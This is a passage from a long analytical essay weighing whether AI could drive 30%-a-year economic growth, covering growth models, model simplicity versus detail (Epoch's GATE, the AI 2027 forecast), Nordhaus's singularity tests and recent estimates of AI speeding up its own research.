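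Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to rule out growth of 3%. According to Davidson, growth in gross world product first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. This is a good answer to anyone who calls 30% growth impossible. But it doesn't show that ratios are the right way to compare growth rates, and the first date depends on very uncertain figures.

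Jones also asked what annual growth of 30% would mean in practice. Income per head would double ten times in about 25 years and end up a thousand times higher. Americans now earn roughly a hundred times what a person needs to survive, so this would be ten times the gain of all human history. He doubted that automation would be enough to achieve this. Even if AI drove every car, for instance, having twice as many cars wouldn't get anyone across town faster. That would require inventing a different way to travel and replacing existing roads, vehicles and businesses, whose owners would try to stop it.

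Davidson suggested that much of the growth could come from kinds of goods and services that already exist. A few people spend more than a million dollars a year, about a hundred times the world's average income. If, within 18 years, AI let everyone live as they do, growth would average about 30% a year.

Dietrich Vollrath, another reviewer, wasn't persuaded by comparisons with the very rich. Jeff Bezos may have 60,000 times as much money as an ordinary American, but he doesn't own 60,000 times as many refrigerators. Much of what rich people buy, such as a suit made from hand-spun yarn, is expensive because it takes a lot of human work. Vollrath put the chance of explosive growth in output at about 0%, even if AI could replace people in every task, and the chance of explosive growth in productivity at perhaps 20%.

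He had two reasons for separating them. One was that people work less as they get richer. If productivity grew by 30% a year and wages by only 10%, someone who started work at 21 would earn four times as much by 35 and could retire. Such early retirement would reduce output in an economy that still needed workers. It would matter much less if machines did all the work, as in the case he was asked about, unless people also stopped investing in machines.

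His other reason is demand, which again involves Baumol's cost disease. If productivity grows by 50% a year for one product and by 10% for another, and people want some of both, overall growth falls towards 10%. Davidson replied that the average income in the world is about a sixth of the American average, so the world economy could grow sixfold before everyone has what Americans have now. Vollrath accepted this point, though at 30% a year, sixfold growth would take less than seven years. For explosive growth to last longer, productivity would have to rise very quickly for nearly every product, or AI would have to keep creating new products that people want.

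Davidson also mentions a suggestion from Anton Korinek, another reviewer of the report, that the economy people take part in might never grow by 30% a year, while a virtual economy of AI systems that trades with it does.

### Steady growth is an extrapolation too

Vollrath thought that Davidson should have started from the 1–4% growth of the modern period and asked for strong reasons to expect anything else. He compared extrapolating past acceleration to predicting a child's weight from her growth as a baby. His daughter tripled her weight in her first year. If she had kept tripling it every year, she would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds at 18, but she weighed a little over 100. A theory of how bodies develop would have given a much better forecast.

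But Vollrath's calculation assumes that the child's weight kept growing exponentially, by the same percentage every year, so it is as much an argument against projecting 2% growth to 2100 as against projecting hyperbolic growth. Economists also have only one world economy on which to test a theory of growth, whereas doctors can check a theory of child development against millions of children.

The Lucas critique applies to steady growth as well. Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that income per head grew steadily because the population, and with it the number of researchers, did too. If that explanation is right, the conditions behind the 2% trend are already disappearing, since the United Nations expects population growth to slow a great deal this century. Income growth should then slow even if AI has little economic effect.

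A defender of the trend would need a theory in which something keeps growth steady. Davidson discusses the economist Pietro Peretto's version of one such theory, in which research spreads over more products as the economy grows. But this version predicts that the number of firms will grow faster than the population, even though many industries are becoming more concentrated. It also implies that output would become infinite if a government banned new firms. Davidson doesn't accept the theory, but he allows that some other force might keep growth steady.

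The claim that growth will stay below 30% is much safer than a forecast of exactly 2% growth until 2100. A modest change in growth would make the 2% forecast wrong, but the claim that growth will stay below 30% would be true if growth were 0%, 2% or 10%. People can doubt explosive growth without believing in the 2% trend, so criticising the trend doesn't refute them.

### Who has to provide the evidence?

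Davidson thinks that people who distrust all growth models should still not rule out another increase in growth, because growth has increased before. He calls this the ignorance story. Ruling out another increase means rejecting every theory that makes one plausible, which is difficult for someone who claims not to know how growth works.

But Davidson bases his own figure of at least 10% on two estimates, not on ignorance. He multiplies a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one third that it then causes explosive growth. Each estimate needs its own evidence. Someone who put both at 10% would get 1%, and pointing to ignorance about past growth wouldn't show that this was too low.

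In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that AI systems will improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than people. He argues that this claim was improbable before anyone looked at the evidence, so it requires extraordinary evidence. Showing that very fast growth is physically possible, or that nothing rules it out, isn't enough. He separates this claim from claims about the economy, which he calls highly contentious but worth taking seriously.

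His principle still applies to them. If someone initially gives explosive growth a probability of 1%, the evidence has to be 99 times as likely with explosive growth as without it to raise that probability to 50%. If they start at 20%, the evidence only has to be four times as likely. How much evidence someone should demand therefore depends on their starting probability, which depends on their choice of reference class. Explosive growth is a much more extraordinary claim to someone who compares AI with electricity than to someone who compares it with farming and industry.

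Thorstad's argument is stronger when he says that fast growth would have to be sustained. Evidence that growth has started to accelerate doesn't show how far the acceleration will go. This counts against a literal singularity more than against a decade of 30% growth.

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. Forecasters need similar past cases or a well-tested theory, and here they have neither, so the estimates are mostly guesses. The case for explosive growth has slightly more support, since growth has accelerated before and economists have a theory of why. But nobody has tested that theory on an economy in which machines replace labour.

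A finance ministry needs a growth rate to plan pensions and debt, even if every estimate is uncertain. If it plans only for 2% growth, it in effect treats every other outcome as impossible. It could instead check whether its plans would still work if growth were much slower or much faster, which doesn't require agreement on how likely each outcome is.

### What economists expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey on AI and growth that ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. The respondents were 69 leading economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy research, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasts, and 401 members of the public. The working paper of the same name reports that the median respondent in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030. The median forecast for US growth was 2.5% a year,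 compared with the 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run that government agencies and private forecasters typically predict.

An extra half a percentage point of annual growth would make the economy about 13% larger after 25 years, which is a big gain by ordinary standards but far from explosive growth. The economists expected so little growth even though, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026), the average economist saw a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030. They seem to think, as Clancy does, that AI can become much more capable without changing growth much, at least at first.

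Economists are less uncertain than they were a few years ago, if the surveys are comparable. Clancy and Besiroglu cite a survey from before their debate in which 20% of economic experts thought that AI developed over the next ten years would affect growth more than the internet had, and 61% were unsure. Davidson notes that the experts in the older survey of growth to 2100 rated their own knowledge of the subject at only about 6 out of 10.

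These surveys are evidence that economists don't expect explosive growth soon. They are weaker evidence about the rest of the century, because most economists have spent their careers studying the same decades of steady growth, which may partly explain why they agree. A 2.5% forecast is also compatible with several of the long-run models, including the version of Jones and Tonetti's private-sector simulation in which growth later explodes.

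## Is simplicity a weakness in a model?

Even the most detailed model of the world economy leaves nearly everything out, so the common objection to these forecasts, that an equation with three or four parameters can't fully describe the economy, applies to larger models too. How much an omission matters depends partly on whether someone is using the model to explain growth or to forecast it.

### How something could happen, and why it did

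Economists often learn from models that nobody thinks are accurate descriptions. Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, discusses George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used car market, in which each owner knows the quality of his own car but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. If the price is $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. With quality spread evenly, the average car on sale is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. The same happens at every other price, so no cars are sold.

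In reality people sell used cars all the time, but Sugden thinks Akerlof's model shows an extreme form of a real tendency for bad cars to drive out good ones when sellers know more than buyers. One can likewise treat the infinite output of a hyperbolic growth model as an extreme form of the tendency for growth to speed up when output can buy more of every input. However, nobody can yet study how strong this tendency is in an economy where machines do all the work, the way economists can study Akerlof's effect in real car markets.

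Sugden's other example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin are scattered over a board of 64 squares, with some squares left empty. A coin moves if fewer than a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. After a few rounds the two kinds usually end up in sharply separate areas, although a coin stays where it is even when two-thirds of its neighbours are of the other kind.

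The model shows that cities could become segregated even if people had only mild preferences about their neighbours. It doesn't show that this is what happened in Chicago, where differences in income and education may have mattered too. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, call an account of how something could happen a how-possibly explanation, and an account of how it did happen a how-actually explanation.

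They argue that a toy model can more easily provide the second kind if it belongs to a well-tested theory. An astronomer can calculate the earth's orbit as if the sun and the earth were alone in space. This is a toy model too, but the astronomer can use Newton's laws to add the moon and the other planets and get a more accurate orbit. Schelling's model has no such theory behind it, so someone who wants to add incomes has to guess how they affect the result.

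Growth models are more like Schelling's board than like a model of the earth's orbit, because economists have no accepted laws for adding birth rates, land or politics to a simple model. Kremer's model is a how-possibly explanation of the long acceleration in growth. His comparison of isolated societies takes it some way towards a how-actually explanation, because it tests whether larger populations produced faster technological change. But the comparison doesn't establish that population size caused the industrial revolution.

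The models of full automation describe something that hasn't happened, so they can only show how it could happen. That was enough for Davidson, who mainly wanted to know whether economics rules out explosive growth.

### Does a mechanism make a curve more believable?

If two curves fit the historical record equally well, the fit gives no reason to prefer either. A mechanism that explains why growth followed one of them can give a reason, if it also predicts something besides the curve. For example, suppose Kremer's result for isolated societies had an 80% chance of appearing if population drives technology, and a 40% chance otherwise. Finding it would double the odds in favour of the population theory, however well other curves fit world output. Hanson's growth modes make no prediction about isolated societies, so this evidence neither supports nor weakens them.

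A mechanism that only explains known facts adds much less than one that also predicts something new, because people can find a plausible mechanism for almost any curve. For example, those who think growth departed from its earlier pattern only once, around the industrial revolution, can cite high wages, cheap coal and organised research as causes.

Sugden suggests some ways to judge whether a model's world is credible. Its assumptions should fit together naturally and agree with what is known about causes in the real world. If they don't, the modeller may have chosen them to get a particular answer. The result should also hold when the modeller changes details that aren't meant to matter. For example, Sugden expects Schelling's coins to still separate on a board of triangles or hexagons.

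The prediction of explosive growth passes this last test fairly well, as long as output can buy something as useful as a worker. But Sugden points out that trying different versions of a model only provides evidence about models. Changing the savings rate in a growth model can't show that machines will replace nurses, just as changing the shape of Schelling's board can't show that real people have the preferences he assumed.

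### Why fewer parameters can forecast better

A model used for forecasting can also fit the past too closely. Suppose a quantity rises by one each year, but small errors make the first five measurements 1.2, 1.7, 3.3, 3.8 and 5.1. The best straight line misses all five slightly and predicts 6.0 for the sixth year, which is correct. A curve with five parameters can pass exactly through every measurement, but it predicts 13.2. Statisticians call this overfitting, because the extra parameters have fitted the errors, which won't repeat.

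The statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how much to allow for this. His criterion gives each model the score

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of parameters and L is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model. A lower score is better. On average, a parameter that the model doesn't need raises ln L by about half a unit for the data used to fit it, and lowers it by about half a unit for new data of the same kind. The fit to the old data is therefore about one unit too flattering for each parameter. An extra parameter improves the score only if it makes the data at least 2.7 times as probable.

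A model with few parameters can still overfit if a researcher tries enough variables. In *Simple versus complex forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2015) describe an experiment in which James Peach and James Webb built 150 economic models from randomly chosen variables. By the usual statistical measures, these meaningless models fitted about as well as models published in economics journals.

Akaike's criterion is a good reason to distrust a growth curve with many bends. It helps less in choosing between a straight line, an exponential and a basic hyperbola, because all three are simple.

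Akaike's criterion also assumes that new data will come from the same process as the old. No past economy had machines that could do nearly all human work, so a parameter for their effect wouldn't improve the fit to past growth. The criterion's penalty for extra parameters would remove it, although it might matter more than any other parameter for growth in 2060. A model of steady growth can likewise seem sufficient only because the past data predate such machines.

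### Simple and complex methods compared

Green and Armstrong reviewed 32 papers that made a total of 97 comparisons between simple and complex forecasting methods. The simple methods were more accurate or about as accurate in 81 of the comparisons. In the 25 papers that reported the size of the errors, the complex methods had errors 27% larger on average.

But they define a simple method as one that the people using the forecast can understand, not one with few variables. One of their successful examples predicts American presidential elections by giving equal weight to 27 variables. Its errors were 48% smaller than those of the typical model it drew on. By this definition, Roodman's growth model may well be complex even though its main equation has few parameters, because few finance ministers could explain the mathematics of its random term.

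Green and Armstrong call their assessments crude, and they had to judge for themselves which methods counted as simple. They have also long advocated simple methods, though they asked other researchers for evidence against their view. The evidence is also rather old. In one competition they discuss, the typical neural network forecast was 4% less accurate than assuming no change, but methods that used machine learning won later rounds of the best-known series of forecasting competitions, in 2018 and 2020.

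The larger problem is that most of these forecasts were short-term. One competition tested forecasts of 1,001 series, such as monthly sales, up to 18 months ahead. With so many forecasts, researchers can learn which method usually works. But if large changes are rare, a method that assumes little change will do well on average even if it misses every one of them. Suppose growth stays the same in 99 decades and increases tenfold in the hundredth. Predicting no change would be right 99% of the time, but that record wouldn't help us tell whether the next decade is the exception.

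The success of simple forecasting methods also gives little support to the hyperbolic model. Many of the successful methods predict no change, or assume that a trend will gradually weaken when its future is uncertain. Applied to world output, they would predict steady or slowing growth rather than the accelerating growth that the hyperbola predicts.

### What Epoch's detailed model adds

Adding something important that a simple model leaves out can make the model harder to understand. Reutlinger and colleagues give the example of a model of youth unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 simulated people, based on real demographic data. It is more realistic than Schelling's board, but so complicated that a researcher probably can't grasp how it produces its results.

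Epoch AI built a much more detailed model of AI and growth, which it describes in *GATE* (2025). It has three connected parts:

1. The first turns spending on chips and research into effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms.
2. The second uses effective compute to work out which tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available to do them.
3. The third combines people, digital workers and capital to produce output, some of which then pays for more AI.

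In the model, an imaginary planner decides how much the world saves and invests so that consumption is as valuable as possible over the long run. It has nearly forty inputs, which anyone can change on Epoch's website.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) found that with the model's default inputs, growth could exceed 20% a year when AI had automated only 30% of tasks. It passed 30% a year when AI had automated between 50% and 70%. They had expected bottlenecks to hold growth back more.

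Potlogea and Ho then added three frictions. AI companies captured only part of the benefit of their research, investors didn't know how much work AI would eventually be able to do, and workers who lost their jobs to AI couldn't move to other tasks. The frictions slowed growth less than Potlogea and Ho expected. With all three in place, growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around the point of full automation.

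A simpler formula helps explain GATE's default result. GATE's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6. At that value, unlimited machine labour in 30% of tasks would multiply the economy's total labour by about 1.7 if workers stayed in their current tasks, and by about 2.5 if displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks. If capital kept pace, output would rise in proportion, which is equivalent to three to five years of growth at 20% a year. Growth could therefore continue at that rate only if AI kept taking over more tasks.

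The frictions are also less varied than they look, because none of them affects the assumption that enough computing power can replace any worker. Two discourage investment, and the third stops workers from moving. The results show that explosive growth in this model doesn't depend on perfect investors or on workers who change jobs easily, but they can't show that computing power will be enough to replace everyone.

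The computing power needed to train an AI system that could do every task is among the most uncertain inputs. GATE's default is about 10^36.5 operations, roughly 60 billion times the largest training run in the model's starting data. Users can choose values from 10^33 to 10^41, a hundred-million-fold range.

### Where the detailed model goes wrong

With its default inputs, GATE predicts the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027. The International Monetary Fund expects 3.4%, and Potlogea and Ho call GATE's figure extremely unlikely. They present the model as a source of general insights rather than precise predictions, which is a reasonable use for it. But their main finding is about how easily growth speeds up, and a forecast so far off in its third year is a reason to doubt that finding too.

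The model's figure for investment is even further from reality. According to GATE, the best amount for the world to invest in AI in 2025 was about $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, yet the model starts from actual spending on computing of about $200 billion a year. Adding the frictions that affect research and investors lowered the recommended share only to around 15%.

Potlogea and Ho don't know why the gap is so large. They take it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they allow that investors may have noticed something the model leaves out. An omission from the model seems more likely to explain most of a gap this size. Companies can be too cautious, but for underinvestment to explain most of the gap, all the world's investors would have to be missing an enormous opportunity to profit.

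A detailed model does not necessarily include more of what matters. GATE leaves out improvements in technology outside AI, and with them the possibility that AI would speed up research in general, a feedback at the centre of many simple models. *GATE* explains that including this would often have led to hyperbolic growth, which is difficult to handle in a model where a planner weighs up all future consumption. This omission probably makes GATE's predictions too low, while others, such as the data needed to train AI, probably make them too high.

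Potlogea and Ho also warn that if they kept adding bottlenecks to the model until its forecast looked sensible, they might only be forcing it to give the answer they expected. Sugden raises a similar worry about assumptions chosen to produce a result.

Mistakes are also harder to find among so many inputs. One table in the paper limits algorithmic improvement to a factor of 10,000 by default, but the explanation below it gives 100,000. The table's default for the returns to software research is outside the range printed beside it. These may be typos that had no effect on the simulations, but a reader can't tell. A similar mistake in Kremer's two-line model would be obvious to anyone who worked through it.

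### Detail that hides a guess

Epoch calls GATE an integrated assessment model, a term borrowed from climate economics, where such models connect emissions to temperature and temperature to economic damage. Governments have used them to estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

The economist Robert Pindyck thinks these models are nearly useless for choosing policy. In *Climate Change Policy*, he objects that some inputs are arbitrary but have huge effects on the answer. One is the discount rate, which determines how much a future loss counts today. A loss of $1,000 a century from now counts as about $52 at a rate of 3% a year, but just over $1 at 7%. GATE users can choose a discount rate from the same range, and their choice affects how much the planner invests in AI.

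Pindyck's other main target is the damage function, the equation that converts higher temperatures into lost output. In a passage quoted by the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, he says that scientists can at least use physics to estimate how much emissions warm the planet. He sees no theory or data to rely on for the damage, so he says modellers invent both the equation and its numbers. The physics in such a model may be very good, but the final estimate still depends on the invented damage function.

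Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, argues that the models create an illusion of knowledge and precision that can mislead governments. Some economists suggest giving each uncertain input a range of possible values, each with a probability, instead of a single value. Pindyck rejects this because varying the inputs won't correct the equations if nobody knows the right ones. He prefers a simpler, more transparent approach.

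The step in GATE that most resembles the damage function goes from computing power to the share of work that AI can do. Engineers have good data on the price and speed of chips but know much less about how much computing power it would take to automate a plumber's work. *GATE* reports only weak evidence about how early automation would start on the way to full automation. Epoch publishes these inputs and lets people change them, so it is more open than the modellers Pindyck has in mind. But changing the inputs doesn't test whether the equation has the right form.

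Pindyck's argument also applies to simple growth models. Roodman estimated his exponent from data, but he had to choose a power law first. Still, readers of a one-line equation can at least see which choice to question.

### One curve inside the AI 2027 forecast

A forecast can look detailed and still depend mostly on one simple curve. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI soon becomes far more capable than people. To support the scenario, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the programming work of an AI company better than its best engineers. They gave probability ranges for many inputs and ran many simulations.

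One of their two main models started from METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete. They considered several ways it might grow, and gave a large share of the probability to superexponential growth, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes 4.5 and the third about four. All the doublings, however many there are, fit into 50 months, because the total is 5 / (1 − 0.9). The length of the starting horizon doesn't affect when the horizon becomes infinite. The table uses these illustrative numbers to show how long AI would take to reach tasks that need a month of human work, or about 167 hours.

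| Starting time horizon | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 37 months | 27 months |
| One second | 96 months | 43 months |

A system that starts with a one-second horizon needs almost five years more than one that starts with a one-hour horizon if the horizon doubles at a steady rate, but only 16 months more if it follows the accelerating curve.

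In June 2025, the blogger titotal published a critique of the forecast. He showed that the superexponential curve largely determined the result, and that the predicted date barely changed even when the starting horizon was absurdly short. He also argued that the curve had little theoretical support and didn't match METR's earlier data well. Other curves could fit the same few data points and give very different forecasts.

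Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected parts of the model. He defended the accelerating curve by arguing that an AI system as capable as people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Steady doubling could never reach infinity, so the doublings would have to speed up at some stage. He and titotal also disagreed about whether a forecast should include influences that nobody has been able to measure. Lifland thought it should if they were likely to be important.

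His argument about infinity is a fair reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually. But it doesn't show that the bend has begun, or that each doubling should take 10% less time rather than 2%. At 2%, the doublings would take 250 months in total instead of 50. Lifland is right that leaving out acceleration is also an assumption, but the choice of 10% needed more support than this argument provides.

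The AI Futures Project released a new model in December 2025. It calculates progress from computing power, the work of human researchers and the help AI gives them, and it still allows later doublings to become easier. Its forecast for the automation of coding was several years later than the old model's, mainly because its makers now expected AI to speed up research less before then.

Titotal could find these problems because the forecasters had published their code, which counts in their favour. But he needed a long technical analysis to show how much their forecast depended on one curve. If they had published only that curve, with the sentence "we assume that each doubling takes 10% less time", readers could have seen the problem in a minute.

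### What each kind of model conceals

Critics of simple models can point out that an equation doesn't show what it omits. Roodman's, for example, has no term for birth rates. Simple models can also produce extremely confident predictions, such as his probability of 10^−69 that output never becomes infinite. People building a detailed model at least have to choose some value for investment costs or job changes, and they may discover that one of these matters more than they thought.

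The best argument for simple models is that people can see the assumptions and replace them, as Jones and Tonetti did with the elasticity of substitution and Ord did with the power law. Critics of a model with forty inputs often have to spend weeks working out which assumption produced the answer. An intuitive forecast of 2% growth is harder to check than either kind of model.

Simplicity is therefore a weakness when a model omits a factor that would change its answer, and modelers can test for this by adding one factor at a time. For example, adding a one-year delay hardly matters in the hyperbolic economy described earlier, but adding falling birth rates to Kremer's model ends the acceleration.

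## Can the models be tested before the outcome is known?

If machines were about to replace most human labour, several measurements should change well before growth reached 30% a year. The table gives rough predictions for the next five years under three views that the models support.

| Measurement | Growth stays near its present rate | Bottlenecks let growth rise only slowly | Machines soon replace most labour |
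|---|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | little change | little change | rises fast |
| Investment in AI | levels off | grows about as fast as revenue from AI | keeps growing much faster than output |
| Productivity growth | 1–2% a year | slightly higher | far above the postwar record |
| AI progress from a fixed research effort | slows down | may speed up for a while | keeps speeding up |
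| Long-term real interest rates | little change | slightly higher | several points higher, if investors see it coming |

Steady growth and slow acceleration are almost impossible to tell apart over five years. In Jones and Tonetti's private-sector simulations, growth of income per head rises by only half a percentage point by 2075, and one recession could hide a difference of that size. Models that predict rapid change are easier to disprove. GATE's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027, for example, can be checked in little more than a year.

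### Nordhaus's six tests

The economist William Nordhaus examined whether such changes had begun in the United States. His paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, was published in 2021 (Nordhaus, 2021), but the results here come from an earlier version (Nordhaus, 2017), with data up to 2014 or 2015. By "singularity" he means growth above 20% a year, not infinite output.

His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital" such as computers and software:

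growth of output = α × growth of effective capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour

Here α is capital's share of income, and effective capital counts the quality of machines as well as their number. If the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs is above 1, firms buy so much more information capital as it gets cheaper that α rises towards 1. Output then grows as fast as effective capital, and some of the extra output is invested in more capital, so growth keeps speeding up. If the elasticity is below 1, α falls towards 0, and even very rapid progress in computing eventually adds almost nothing to growth.

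In Nordhaus's example, the number of workers stays constant, capital improves by 10% a year, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1.25. Growth changes little for decades, then explodes after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are rising by 200% a year, although workers receive almost none of total income.

| Test | Result | When growth might pass 20% on the trend |
|---|---|---|
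| Is the elasticity between capital and labour above 1? | Unclear: close to 1 | – |
| Is productivity growth rising? | No: it peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | – |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Yes: by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | about 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Is capital rising ever faster relative to output? | No: the ratio fell slowly, then levelled off | – |
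| Is information capital a growing part of all capital? | Yes, mainly because of intellectual property | more than 100 years away |
| Are statisticians missing fast productivity growth? | No sign of it | – |

For the last test, Nordhaus reasoned that if computers were improving faster than the statistics showed, total factor productivity (TFP) would grow unusually fast in the industries that use them, because those industries would seem to produce more from the same inputs. He found no broad sign of this.

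He also checked whether people spent a growing share of their income on products with rapidly falling prices, which would raise average growth. Across 89 categories of American consumption since 1929, spending shifted slightly away from these products, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

The two positive results are weak. Part of the rise in capital's share may come from housing or from errors in the data. Nordhaus estimated a date by extending the rise in a straight line until capital received 80% of income, the point at which growth passes 20% in his simulation. But his model implies that the process speeds up, so a straight line is an odd way to estimate the date.

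On Overcoming Bias, Hanson discussed an earlier draft under the title *Failed Singularity Model*, which seems too strong. The tests show that information capital wasn't taking over the American economy by 2014, but they can't detect a change that would begin only once machines could do most kinds of work.

Later evidence has changed the picture only a little. The studies of capital and labour that Jones and Tonetti cite all put the elasticity below 1, which would turn the first result from unclear to negative. The share of private-sector income going to computers, the equipment at the centre of Nordhaus's story, is still not rising and has fallen since the late 1990s. The evidence on productivity is less clear, because the San Francisco Fed's model gave mixed signals for the end of 2025. In July 2026, Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* described American productivity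 growth as fairly robust but nothing amazing.

### From faster work to more output

AI can greatly speed up a task without much effect on productivity statistics. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match.

A simple calculation shows how both figures could be right. Suppose that coding is 36% of the work on a release, and that AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while testing, design and everything else take as long as before. Each release then takes 77% of the original time, so a team can produce 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time at all, the increase would be only 56%. This is the bottleneck argument applied to one industry, where there are data to support it. The missing downloads suggest another bottleneck after release, since people have only so much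 use for new software.

Executives report even smaller effects. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 of them, and nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percent a year.

The same problem arises in AI companies, where people often use the amount of code as a sign of progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research. He calculates that coding agents still made researchers more than twice as productive, if each line of code is as useful and concise as before. That is a large assumption, because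 AI can easily write ten lines where a person would write five. Kwa adds that some of his colleagues disagree with him.

### Is the loop in AI research strong enough?

AI companies should notice an explosive feedback loop before it shows up in national statistics. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong that loop would have to be. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up even with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of computing power. This requires that

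(effect of research effort on algorithms) × (effect of algorithms on capability) × (effect of capability on research effort) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%.

The estimate of how research effort affects algorithms comes from comparing growth rates. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, and the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year. The effect is therefore set at 1, which means that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency.

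They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if 4.5 points are enough to double research effort again, which requires each point to raise research effort by slightly more than 15%.

The last number is the hardest to measure. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for it, so they estimate it roughly from two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff said AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. If the effect is that strong, doubling research effort would eventually make algorithms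 about five times as efficient as they would otherwise be, but progress would not keep accelerating by itself.

The fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Faster engineers also raise total research effort by less than the survey suggests, because experiments still need computers. For both reasons, 9% looks too high as an average for the period.

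But the effect per point could have risen recently, which the average wouldn't show. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each point would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect is probably growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which algorithms for the whole process of building a model improve tenfold a year. If research inputs still triple each year, the first number in their condition would be about 2.1 instead of 1. The threshold would then fall to about 7% per point, and 9% would be enough. But research inputs may be growing much faster now. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. If inputs have grown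 much faster than the estimate assumes, each unit of research achieves less, and the threshold rises again. The finding that the loop is still too weak is a reasonable best guess, but one of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues list would reverse it.

Even a self-sustaining loop might not speed up the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad ones that most jobs require. Computers can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a proof is correct, so AI may improve quickly at such tasks but slowly at work whose quality is hard to judge.

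### What the laboratories' data show

The writer Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The central numbers of Cunningham and colleagues imply that less than a doubling would be enough.

Naam relies partly on OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. They had an 80% success rate on tasks that were typically about 15 minutes long, and that length did not increase noticeably between January and July 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, by contrast, had an 80% success rate on METR's coding tasks of about three hours. Anthropic reported that its AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of its research tasks but completed none entirely by itself. All the figures on research tasks come from the companies,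 and Naam admits that they are not directly comparable with METR's results.

His evidence counts against the idea that AI can already do research alone. It is weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, because an assistant that needs frequent help can still make a researcher much faster. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also find that each step of AI progress costs more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The growth models already allow for this, so the finding rules out an explosion only if the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than AI adds to the research effort.

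Naam also argued in September 2026 that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up, but evidence from that April had already made this doubtful. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared curves, including straight lines and hyperbolas, by how well they predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A new kind of model can cause a burst of progress without any feedback loop, so the result doesn't show that AI was speeding up its own development.

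Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026, the company said its models had not reached this threshold, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR then spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

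Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the results of METR's wider investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the present speed-up to the use of AI, but this estimate is very uncertain.

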